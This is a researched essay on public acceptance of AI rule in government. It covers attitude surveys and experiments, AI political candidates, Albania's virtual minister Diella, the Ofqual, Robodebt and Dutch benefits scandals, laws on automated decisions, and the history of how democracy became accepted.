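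Performance can affect opinion even about machines that kill. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, including a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. Support was 41% when the weapons were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they were described as more effective and as protecting American soldiers. The descriptions differed in purpose as well as performance, so better performance may account for only part of the 20-point difference. Still, for many people, an objection that sounded like a matter of principle depended on whether the weapons offered them a benefit.

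### Who wants AI in politics?

People's willingness to accept AI in politics also depends on what they think democracy is for. In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, König (2023) surveyed 1,115 Germans about six uses of AI, from routine office work to standing for election. Support fell as the AI's authority grew, and only routine office work scored above the middle of the five-point scale. Support for letting AI make decisions in place of politicians was very low, though about one in ten respondents were at least neutral about it.

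König also measured how strongly respondents agreed with five ideas of democracy and compared this with their support for AI that replaces politicians:

| Idea of democracy | Link with support for replacing politicians with AI |
|---|---|
| Liberal: many views compete, and people can keep challenging decisions | Lower support |
| Populist: politics should carry out the one true will of the people | Lower support |
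| Technocratic: experts should find the best policy | No link |
| Post-democratic: citizens should leave politicians to get on with governing | Higher support |
| Majoritarian-relativist: government should give people whatever they currently want | Higher support |

The technocratic result is surprising because the case for AI rule is mostly a case for competence, which should appeal to people who want experts in charge. König suggests that these people are thinking of human experts. Respondents who were unhappy with politics were also hardly more favourable to AI than other respondents. This fits the doubts about the 2021 European poll on giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, since disliking politicians does little to increase support for AI when the question does not also offer fewer politicians.

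Support for less powerful uses of AI was linked to respondents' optimism about AI in general, and barely to their ideas of democracy. The link with optimism was less than half as strong for AI that replaces politicians. Good experiences with AI at work or in a hospital might therefore make people welcome it in a tax office without making them want it in parliament. König did not randomly assign ideas of democracy, so something else could explain these links, and other countries may differ. In a 2020 survey of 142 countries that Biały and colleagues describe, 47% of people in North America but 11% in East Asia were worried about harm from AI decision-making.

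### Is a say valuable in itself?

In both German experiments, AI's weak point was giving people a say. How much this would keep people from accepting AI rule depends partly on why they want a say. They may value taking part, or they may only want to get their way. If they only want to get their way, a machine that reliably gave them what they wanted might satisfy them just as well.

*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a 2024 laboratory experiment by Christoph Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale that did not involve AI. Participants, mostly students, earned money by doing a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default, a random draw picked the recipient. Participants could pay to replace the draw with a vote, and the voting rules varied in how much influence they gave each participant over where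 the money went.

The more influence participants could have, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax. The researchers concluded that people were paying to send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for participation itself. Most participants believed, correctly, that others would vote for their own preferred recipients, so having a vote was a good way to direct the money.

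This is encouraging for supporters of AI rule, but only moderately, because the experiment compared voting with a lottery, not with a wise ruler. To test whether people would give up a vote for good results, researchers would need a version in which someone else reliably picked recipients the participants liked. People might also feel differently about a law that governs their lives than about a small donation.

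Research on procedural justice gives more reason to think that people value the process itself. Tyler based his finding about why people obey on interviews in the 1980s with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. Their willingness to obey depended largely on whether they felt the authorities had treated them fairly. Treatment seemed fair when they could tell their side, the decision-maker was neutral, and the authorities showed them respect and seemed to mean well. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, people thought a decision fairer if they could give their opinion, even after it was too late to change anything. They thought it fairer still if they could speak before the decision, so influence over the outcome mattered too.

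If Tyler's theory carries over to machines, people should judge a decision partly by how the machine reached it, even when the result is the same. The EU budget experiment fits this well, because people found the same budget less acceptable when AI set it alone. Trust also fell when Wuttke and colleagues mentioned weak appeals and opacity, which fits the theory too.

The wind experiment fits less well. Participants thought the citizens' council gave people more of a say, but they were about as willing to accept the decision when AI picked the sites. Their acceptance depended far more on whether they liked wind power. In the redistribution experiment, too, money strongly influenced how people rated a decision. Tyler never claimed that results don't matter, but these experiments suggest that a fair process may count for little when people care a lot about the result.

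Explaining decisions helps only partly. In a 2024 German study that Biały and colleagues review, more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. It is also unclear whether a machine could satisfy Tyler's other conditions. A machine might seem more neutral than a judge, but a defendant may not feel that it can respect her or mean well.

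None of these experiments with AI directly tests the most important part of Tyler's theory, that people obey authorities they think are fair. Participants gave ratings or said which decision-maker they preferred, but nobody had a chance to disobey an AI official. The tax experiment measured compliance but did not involve a machine.

### From algorithm aversion to language models

Earlier research suggested a simpler explanation, that people dislike algorithms. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed participants a statistical model making forecasts. People who had seen it make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. They later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

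Algorithm aversion has not held up as a general law. According to Engel, more recent work finds that attitudes depend on the context and that better design can change them. Lünich and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which human mistakes damaged legitimacy more than algorithmic ones. A general dislike of algorithms also can't explain why most people in the redistribution experiment preferred an algorithm.

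A bigger problem is that much of this evidence predates the AI systems people now use. König and the two German teams collected their answers before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. At that time, "an AI system" probably made people think of something closer to a spreadsheet than a conversation. A language model can take a complaint, explain a decision in plain words and answer follow-up questions, so it could offer people some of the voice and respect that Tyler thought important. But people might feel patronised if the conversation could never change the decision.

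Few studies of why people accept or reject machine decisions cover generative AI or public administration. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed in early 2025, 16 were about generative AI and 21 were about public administration. *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants see how a human or an AI system has divided money between other people. They can either accept the split or pay a small fee to learn more and change it. This could produce stronger evidence than ratings do, because participants have to give up money to overrule the machine.

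Engel and colleagues gave four language models three versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. All four models were more willing than human participants to pull a lever to redirect a runaway trolley. Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a bridge or to let a patient die who would otherwise have survived, but the other three were not. Instructions to follow a particular moral theory worked well on Gemini but hardly at all on Llama. A country that handed moral decisions to a language model would therefore have to choose which one, and voters would have good reason to want a say.

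### Which objections could a better machine remove?

Better performance could answer the objections that AI makes mistakes, costs too much or would not achieve the government's goals. The consumer and weapons studies suggest that many people change their minds for reasons like these. But promises may not be enough, since participants in the EU budget experiment read that the AI would aim for the best possible results and still expected it to do worse than politicians. People may need to see AI succeed first, perhaps for years and in less important jobs.

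Changing institutions would do more to answer objections about appeals, explanations and dependency than improving the machine would. A government could keep human judges to hear appeals and enough trained staff to take the work back. Better performance might make these problems worse, because it makes the cost of keeping staff on standby harder to justify, and a more capable system may be harder to check. Human judges who could overrule every decision would end AI rule, so its supporters might prefer appeals to a second, independent AI system. None of these experiments tested whether people would find that fair.

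Some objections to machine decisions have nothing to do with performance. A person who thinks citizens should set their own goals will not change her mind because a machine is better at reaching them. Greater accuracy also cannot settle whether it is right to sacrifice one patient for five. Most participants in the Global Dialogues surveys seem to have had an objection of this sort.

The wish for a say is harder to classify. If people want a vote mostly to get the results they like, as the tax experiment suggests, a very good AI government could make many of them care less about voting. But it could not do this for everyone, because people want incompatible things. Most participants in the tax experiment liked recipients who were also popular with others, so they had little to fear from a vote. In a country divided over abortion or immigration, even a perfect machine would disappoint millions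 of people, who could no longer hope to get their way by winning the next election.

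## What happened when AI systems ran for office or made official decisions?

Elections and official decisions are a harder test of acceptance than polls, because people who answer a poll do not have to live with their answer. Voters give power to a real candidate, and people who dislike an official decision have a reason to fight it. Nobody has yet tried AI rule, and in the closest cases people were always in charge of the machine.

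### Candidates who promised to follow a machine

Election laws require a human candidate, so an "AI candidate" is really a person who promises to consult or obey a machine. The best-known cases are:

| Candidate | Election | Votes | The machine's job | The human's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI Mayor" | Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | 4,013 (9.3%) | Analyse petitions and city data, recommend policies | Michihito Matsuda would be mayor |
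| "AI Steve" | UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | 179 (0.3%) | Talk to residents and collect their proposals | Steve Endacott would sit in Parliament and vote as residents wished |
| "VIC" | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 primary | 327 (about 3%) | Make every decision | Victor Miller would hold office and carry the decisions out |

Only VIC, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, came close to AI rule. YouGov described its candidacy to British respondents. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that a bot could not hold office, but Miller stayed on the ballot as the human candidate. OpenAI then said it had acted against the bot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning. If Miller had won, the company could have disabled the mayor's decision-maker without consulting voters. Miller could also have broken his promise to obey VIC at any time, since no law would have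 held him to it.

AI Steve was closer to direct democracy. Endacott, a businessman who chaired an AI company, planned to have local volunteers score the policies that came out of residents' conversations with the chatbot. Votes against him are therefore weak evidence that voters rejected machine authority.

The low vote totals are weak evidence that voters were rejecting AI, because little-known newcomers usually do badly even when AI isn't involved. Matsuda came last of three in Tama, though only 444 votes behind the second-place candidate, and lost again in a later election.

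In September 2025, a small Japanese party called Path to Rebirth announced that an AI system would be its leader. The party's founder had resigned after it failed to win a seat. A doctoral student, Koki Okumura, became the nominal leader. The AI system was to handle matters such as allocating resources, while members remained free to choose their own politics.

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer, has done much better by running for office himself and using AI to help. He received more than 150,000 votes for governor of Tokyo in 2024, when he used an AI avatar to answer voters' questions, and won a seat in Japan's upper house in 2025. Most people in the surveys said they could accept being governed by a person who uses AI.

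AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* argues that AI candidates will probably always fail because only people can do politics. It treats Albania's virtual minister as a different case because she was meant to handle public procurement, not policy.

### Diella, the virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain official documents. On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented it as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement. He promised that Albania's tenders would be "100% free of corruption", according to Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement*.

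Although Diella had the title of minister, the role Rama described was that of an adviser. He said that the government was not giving Diella responsibility for governing or for final decisions, as the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 reported from an article in *El País*. Diella would process data quickly and provide fast answers. The appointment had sounded like a large transfer of authority, which would have an obvious appeal in procurement, because it is one of the most corrupt parts of the Albanian state and a machine has no relatives to favour.

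The opposition Democratic Party asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. A year later, the government still had not named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026).

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament took the question to the Constitutional Court. The court rejected their case on 8 October 2026 without ruling on its merits, and published its reasons a month later. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the court held that the presidential decrees on the new government had not made Diella a minister. It called Diella a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently.

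The court added that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body given that power by law. Institutions must also keep human oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). So, to answer the opposition's question, the police should look for a person, but the government has not yet said who that is.

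#### The agency and the actor

The reputation of Diella, Albania's supposedly incorruptible AI minister, suffered most from corruption allegations at the agency that developed and runs it, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI). In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption court put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. Courts have not convicted anyone, and ABC Color reports no sign that anybody used Diella itself for wrongdoing.

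Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor. In December 2024 she signed a contract letting the government use them in the e-Albania assistant for one year. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that she learned of Diella's promotion while watching the cabinet presentation at home with her family. Bisha sued the government for €1 million and asked the court to suspend Diella until it decided the case. The court refused in February 2026. Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* quotes her as saying, "People who don't like the prime minister now hate me too."

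#### What Diella does now

There is still no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender. According to ABC Color, the head of the Public Procurement Agency said in September 2026 that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

In November Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would join Diella in procurement. He also dropped his original plan for a process "closed off on Diella's screen" and said that anyone with concerns could check it by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. He expected losing bidders to want to see every page themselves before believing that the right company had won. Even the project's chief promoter had decided that a promise of good results needed some throughput legitimacy to support it.

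#### Were Albanians protesting against the machine?

The large and sometimes violent protests in Albania in 2026 were almost certainly not an uprising against Diella, the country's AI minister. The protesters' demands don't support that interpretation.

Opposition parties called the January and February protests after the corruption charges, and demanded Rama's resignation. Azmer Duleviç, an engineer and independent activist, carried a placard in January with the proverb that a fish rots from the head. According to Digi24, he told *El País* that AI was no cure-all and that its credibility depended on clean data, impartial oversight and real political will. He objected to the people in charge of the machine, so he could consistently accept a similar one from a government he trusted.

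A different series of protests began in late May over a luxury resort linked to Donald Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, and later grew to include demands that Rama leave office, according to Republic World's *Molotovs, Tear Gas And Clashes Rock Albania Capital*. Students joined in the autumn. *Student-led protest against government turns violent in Albania* (2026) attributes their anger to perceived corruption, a lack of jobs and poor education, and does not mention Diella.

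Some people did object to Diella directly. *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (Tirana Times, 2026) reports that opposition lawmakers were furious when the avatar gave a speech in parliament. They accused the government of using the chamber for political marketing. But the early jokes online were mostly about corruption. "Even Diella will be corrupted in Albania," one Facebook user wrote, according to The Express Tribune (2025), and another predicted that stealing would continue and Diella would get the blame.

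This fits several studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, which suggest that people's trust in AI depends on their trust in the institutions that use it. AI may therefore not appeal most where human government is worst, because citizens of a corrupt state have more reason to want an impartial machine but also more reason to doubt that they are getting one.

### Three automated systems that people fought

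Diella apparently had only a title, but some much simpler computer systems have had a great deal of power without one. The three below show how people respond when an automated decision hurts them, although none was an AI ruler, since ministers or officials chose each one and could switch it off.

#### England's exam grades

The pandemic forced the British government to cancel school exams in 2020. In England the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate every pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. For most classes, its statistical model did not use the estimated grades. It predicted the spread of grades from the school's recent results, adjusting for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

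The model was therefore likely to mark down a brilliant pupil at a school that rarely got top grades, because of how earlier pupils there had done. Teachers' estimates counted for more in very small classes, which are more common in private schools. Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, and many pupils lost university places.

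Pupils protested outside the education ministry, some chanting an obscene slogan about the algorithm. Others prepared legal challenges. The government gave in on 17 August, four days after the results, and let pupils have their teacher's grade if it was higher. The head of Ofqual resigned soon afterwards.

The teachers' grades were much more generous than the model's, so pupils had a strong reason to prefer them whatever they thought of algorithms. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about 28% to about 38% when the government switched to teachers' grades. This makes the episode less clear evidence that the public rejected a machine's judgement in favour of a human one. If the model had raised 39% of grades, the crowd outside the ministry would probably have been smaller. But pupils also had a good complaint that the model judged them by their school's past, and a more accurate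 forecast of the national results would not have answered it.

#### Robodebt

Staff at Australia's welfare agency used to investigate when a person's benefit claims did not match tax records. From 2016, a scheme that became known as Robodebt automated most of this work. The system took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

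The method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so the system calculates that the government overpaid her. People in this position had to prove that the calculation was wrong, often with payslips from years before. If they did not reply, the agency could raise the debt anyway.

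According to Australia's Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Two mothers told a later public inquiry about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

People shared their stories through a campaign called #NotMyDebt, and some appealed against their debts. A tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in court, which would have made them public, but it continued the scheme. It conceded only in November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. It later agreed to refund or cancel the debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

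On the ladder of authority, a decision that people can appeal ranks as less powerful than one they can't. Under Robodebt, people could appeal and win, as Carney's rulings showed, but the system went on making the same mistake about everyone else. A right of appeal can therefore protect the people who use it and leave the machine's authority over everyone else almost unchanged.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

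From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the high-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why a score was high.

People made the most destructive choices. The tax authority read the law so strictly that parents could have to repay their entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, for a small mistake such as failing to pay part of the childcare costs. Officials also labelled many parents as fraudsters on thin evidence. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many fell into debt or lost their homes. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

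For years parents lost in court because judges accepted a strict reading of the law. A lawyer, a few members of parliament and journalists kept raising the issue until the highest administrative court changed its position in 2019. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

Two months after the resignation, the prime minister's party again came first in the general election. Australian voters had likewise re-elected their government in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running. Voters weigh many issues, so these results do not show that they approved of either system. The resignation is often cited as proof that the public will not tolerate algorithmic injustice, but the elections suggest that a government can survive an automated system that badly hurts a minority, especially one made up of poor people whom officials accuse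 of cheating.

The speed of the three reversals fits this. English pupils won a reversal in four days. They all received their results on the same morning, nobody suspected them of fraud, and many had parents with influence. Welfare claimants in Australia and parents in the Netherlands received their letters one at a time, and many assumed the mistake was their own. The objection that the public would refuse AI rule depends on people recognising a shared grievance and acting on it together, which happened quickly in only one of these cases.

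### A tax return that people leave alone

People accept many binding automated decisions. In Norway, employers, banks and other institutions report people's income, savings and debts to the tax authority, which uses them to fill in each person's tax return. If employees and pensioners find nothing to correct, the return counts as submitted without any action from them, and a computer calculates the tax. This has been normal since 2008, and no protest movement against it has appeared.

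Robodebt and the Norwegian system both matched government records to work out what people owed. The Norwegian system uses reported figures that people can recognise and shows them these before the decision takes effect, whereas Robodebt invented fortnightly figures and told people to disprove them. Norwegians also trust their government more than most people do, so the same software might draw more complaints in another country.

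Silence is weak evidence that people think a system is legitimate. Some Norwegians may never have thought about who calculates their tax. The system also applies rules that parliament made, and people can challenge the result, so it falls far short of AI rule. But it does show that automation alone is not enough to make people refuse a system, even when it is used to tax them.

Diella's original job in Albania is a smaller example. By September 2025, the chatbot had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 official documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Albanians seem content to get certificates from Diella, though the figures measure use rather than approval, since a citizen who needs a document may have no convenient alternative.

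### The right to a human decision

Several legal systems already restrict decisions made by machines alone. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

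The exceptions are wide. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract or if the person explicitly consents, but the person must then be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. EU or national law can also authorise such decisions, as long as it includes suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" weakens the rule further. Ofqual said its grades were not automated decisions because teachers had ranked the pupils. In the Dutch scandal, an official handled every flagged application. Australia had no equivalent of Article 22. So Article 22, the most famous right to a human decision, would not clearly have prevented any of the three disasters.

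The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed this gap. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. Organisations may no longer be able to avoid Article 22 merely by having a person approve what the computer recommends.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category covers many systems used to assess students, decide on public benefits, handle asylum claims or help judges. Effective oversight includes understanding a system's limits, noticing when one is trusting it too much, and being able to override or stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, but the Act does not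 require a person to make each decision.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind. The same package would loosen Article 22 by making it easier to automate decisions connected with a contract. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 allows organisations to automate most significant decisions if people are told about them, can contest them and can get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records.

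Lawmakers in both places are moving from a general ban on automated decisions, with exceptions, towards general permission, with a right to complain. A human can still reverse most of these decisions, but an ordinary parliamentary majority can weaken that safeguard. A constitution may be harder to get around. Two judges dissented in the Diella case because they thought the court should have decided it on the merits. They held that a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility. If other courts agreed, a government that wanted to give a machine the office of minister as well as the title would first have to change the constitution.

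## How did democracy become widely accepted?

Constitutions have changed before to give power to people lawmakers thought unfit for it. In 1831 about 4% of British adults could vote, and a century later 97% could. There is plenty of evidence that people came to accept democracy, but surprisingly little that most people had ever rejected it, which the argument from moral change also assumes.

### A term of abuse

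For most of its history, "democracy" was close to an insult among educated people. Plato, in *The Republic*, compared a city to a ship whose captain is strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none has learned to steer, and they see no value in a true pilot, who studies the winds and the stars. Readers usually take the captain to be the people and the sailors to be popular politicians. Plato concluded that only those with knowledge should rule. He ranked democracy just above tyranny and thought democracies tended to become tyrannies.

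Many of the men who designed the United States government shared his low opinion of democracy. In *The Federalist 10*, published in November 1787, James Madison called democracies "spectacles of turbulence and contention" and said that they were usually short-lived and ended violently. He feared that a majority with a common interest, such as people in debt, would vote to take everyone else's property, and that nothing in a democracy could stop them.

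Madison, however, used "democracy" to mean a small society whose citizens meet and govern in person. He wanted a republic, in which citizens elect representatives, and he wanted it large enough that no single faction could easily form a majority. Most people today would call that a democracy, at least if every adult could vote. So part of democracy's success comes from a change in what the word means. The phrase "AI rule" might become popular in the same way if people began to use it for a machine they could vote out of office, but that would not be AI rule as defined here.

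The French revolutionaries avoided the word "democracy" too. In La Vie des idées, the historian Pierre Rosanvallon notes that it never came up in their debates on the right to vote between 1789 and 1792. Emmanuel Sieyès, one of the revolution's main theorists, declared that "France is not, and cannot be, a democracy". In America, John Adams attacked his opponents by calling them democrats. They later adopted the label, and by the 1840 presidential election the candidates were arguing over who was the truer democrat.

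Dupuis-Déri (2004), in *The Political Power of Words*, attributes the change partly to politicians who called themselves democrats to stand out from their rivals or to make the existing system seem sacred. If he is right, some leaders began to praise democracy before they intended to share more power. According to Kurunmäki, Nevers and te Velde, the modern idea of democracy as a set of liberal institutions became dominant only in the second half of the twentieth century.

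Nearly all this evidence comes from educated men, most of whom owned property, and there were no opinion polls in 1787 to record what farm labourers thought. Many of the ordinary people who did leave a record wanted the vote. In 1842 the Chartists, a British working-class movement, brought Parliament a petition for votes for all men. It had about 3.3 million signatures, at a time when only around a million people could vote. The House of Commons voted 287 to 49 against hearing the petitioners. The historian and MP Thomas Macaulay warned that universal suffrage would let the poor plunder the rich and was incompatible with civilisation.

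The argument from moral change therefore starts from a doubtful claim, that most people once rejected democracy. Most people in power did reject it, but many without power were demanding it, and we do not know what the rest thought.

### Who got the vote, and who objected

Britain widened the vote in five main stages. The percentages below, from Robert Dahl's *On Democracy* (1998), are the share of people over 20 who could vote in the years nearest to each stage with available figures.

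| Reform | Who gained the vote | Before | After | A common objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class men | 4% | 7% | The system works, and changing it will lead to mob rule |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns | 9% | 16% | Workers are ignorant and easy to bribe |
| 1884 | Many working men in the countryside | 18% | 29% | The new voters will cost Conservatives seats |
| 1918 | Nearly all other men, and most women over 30 | 30% | 74% | Government rests on force, which only men can supply |
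| 1928 | Women on the same terms as men | 74% | 97% | Young women are too frivolous, and women will outvote men |

Prime Minister the Duke of Wellington said in 1830 that he could not imagine a better system than the existing one. The House of Lords rejected a reform bill the next year, and rioters burned part of Bristol. The Lords let reform pass in 1832, after the king agreed to appoint enough new members to outvote them. In 1866 the Liberal MP Robert Lowe helped defeat a modest bill by accusing working men of ignorance, drunkenness and corruption. A year later the Conservatives, who had also opposed that bill, passed a more radical one.

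Opposition to votes for women was different, because some of it came from women. The Women's National Anti-Suffrage League, founded in 1908, collected more than 300,000 signatures against giving women the vote in parliamentary elections. Its members argued that running an empire was men's work, that women already had influence at home and in local government, and that most women did not want the vote. Nobody had good evidence on the last point, since polling did not yet exist.

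Resistance faded quickly once women could vote. In 1917, 55 MPs voted against including women in the reform. In 1928, only ten voted against giving women the vote on equal terms with men. Some opponents had presumably changed their minds, but all of them now had women among their voters and could lose their seats by insulting them.

The British public never voted on these reforms, but Swiss men voted twice on whether women should vote in national elections, so Switzerland provides much better evidence of a change in majority opinion. In February 1959, 67% of the men who voted were against. In February 1971, 66% were in favour. Too few older voters were replaced by younger ones in those twelve years to explain the whole swing, so many men must have changed their minds.

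By 1971 several Swiss cantons (similar to states) had let women vote in their own elections, and men elsewhere could see that little had gone wrong. Protesters had also embarrassed the government in 1969, when it planned to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's votes. But persuasion failed in the small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, where men voted in April 1990 to keep women out of cantonal elections. The country's highest court overruled them that November.

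The Swiss votes are enough to establish the weak form of the argument from moral change, but we can't infer from them how often majorities reverse themselves. Swiss men were also giving their wives and daughters a right they already valued, which is a smaller step than giving up that right.

### Why did people with power agree to share it?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that a rich ruling class facing revolt can promise higher wages or lower taxes, but the poor have little reason to believe the promise, because the rich can break it once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, since the poor can then enforce it at every election.

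Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who passed it, said he wanted to prevent a revolution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the idea in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), using the riots of 1830 and 1831 in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines. Places closer to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831, which suggests fear changed votes.

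The theory fits the later reforms less well. Crowds tore down railings in Hyde Park in 1866, but Britain was not close to revolution, and the Conservatives also wanted to beat the Liberals to a popular reform in 1867. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), argue that many existing voters also stood to gain from a wider franchise. Politicians could win a small electorate with favours, but to win a large one they had to offer things that benefited everybody, such as clean water. Hardly anyone feared a revolution by women under 30 when they gained the vote in 1928.

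War helps explain the timing. Millions of British soldiers had lost their right to vote by 1918 because they no longer met the residence rule, and few politicians wanted to deny them the vote. Once Parliament had to rewrite the rules, it was hard to ignore women who had worked in munitions factories. French women got the vote in 1944 and Japanese women in 1945. Switzerland, which stayed out of both world wars, did not give women the vote in federal elections until 1971. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and Finland in 1906, before either world war, so a world war cannot have been necessary.

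Countries also copied the political systems of successful countries. Many European states adopted parliamentary democracy after Britain, France and the United States won the First World War in 1918, and many turned to dictatorship in the next two decades, when democracies seemed weak and poor. Rosanvallon estimates that even after the Second World War, less than a fifth of the world was democratic. Democracy then spread as colonies became independent, as dictatorships collapsed in southern Europe and Latin America, and as the Soviet Union broke up. If the democracies had lost the Second World War or the Cold War, many people might now consider democracy a failed experiment.

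These explanations are compatible, and in most of them the new rules came before general acceptance. West Germany is the clearest example, because the victorious Allies required it to be a democracy. In 1951, pollsters at the Allensbach Institute asked West Germans when in the century their country had been best off. Only 2% named the present, while 42% named the Nazi years before the war. By 1970, 81% named the present. The question was about how well the country was doing, not about democracy itself, and the economy had boomed in between. Still, West Germans became attached to the country their new system produced, though most of them had not chosen that system.

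The West German case suggests that a government could impose a system first and win people over later, which is encouraging for supporters of AI rule. But the system imposed on West Germans let them vote out the government, as they did in 1969, so nobody can tell from this case whether prosperity would have won them over without elections.

### Does living under democracy make people support it?

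Several studies have tested whether living under democracy increases support for it. *On the endogeneity of political preferences* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, 2015) used 380,000 survey responses, collected in 104 countries between 1994 and 2013, to compare people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. Those with more years of democracy supported it more. About 8.5 extra years made as much difference as having a secondary rather than only a primary education.

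In *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (2024), Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues asked whether the quality of people's experience of democracy affects their support for it. They used surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries and counted how long each person had lived under democracy since the age of six. They measured support by combining answers to four questions about whether it would be good to have a democratic system, a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections, army rule, or experts making decisions in place of the government.

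The researchers then compared age groups within each country, across countries, and across surveys from different years. This controls for many differences between countries that are unrelated to experience of democracy. Germans and Nigerians may answer such questions differently for many reasons, but those reasons should not make Germans of different ages differ from one another in the pattern predicted by when Germany was democratic.

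Living under democracy for ten more years raised people's support for it by about 4% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely their answers vary. If answers followed a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the population to above about 52% of it. Ten years of an economically successful democracy raised support by 4% to 8% of a standard deviation. Living under a democracy that did badly on growth, corruption, public services or peace had no significant effect.

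Two checks make it more likely that experience itself was responsible. Democracy before a person was born had no significant effect on their support for it, and living under democracy did not change people's attitudes to family or neighbours. A general cultural shift that caused both democracy and support for it would probably have shown up in one of these checks. The researchers also found the same pattern among immigrants, whose experience of democracy depended on where they came from and how old they were when they left.

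The effect is real but small. Even 50 years of democracy would move someone from the 50th to about the 58th percentile, far too little to turn widespread rejection into consensus. However, the method can only detect differences between age groups, so it misses most of the change when a whole country changes its mind together, as West Germany may have done. The full effect of experience could therefore be much larger.

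Successful autocracies did not gain support in the same way, which may be the most important result for AI rule. If good results increase support only when people also have a say, a machine that governed brilliantly might not become much more popular. Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln is less sure that democracy is special. In Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*, she says that people get used to any political system, including dictatorship. These views may differ partly because each extra year under autocracy is one less under democracy, so a person who supports democracy less could have grown fond of autocracy or simply never have learned to like democracy. People in dictatorships may also hide their views from interviewers.

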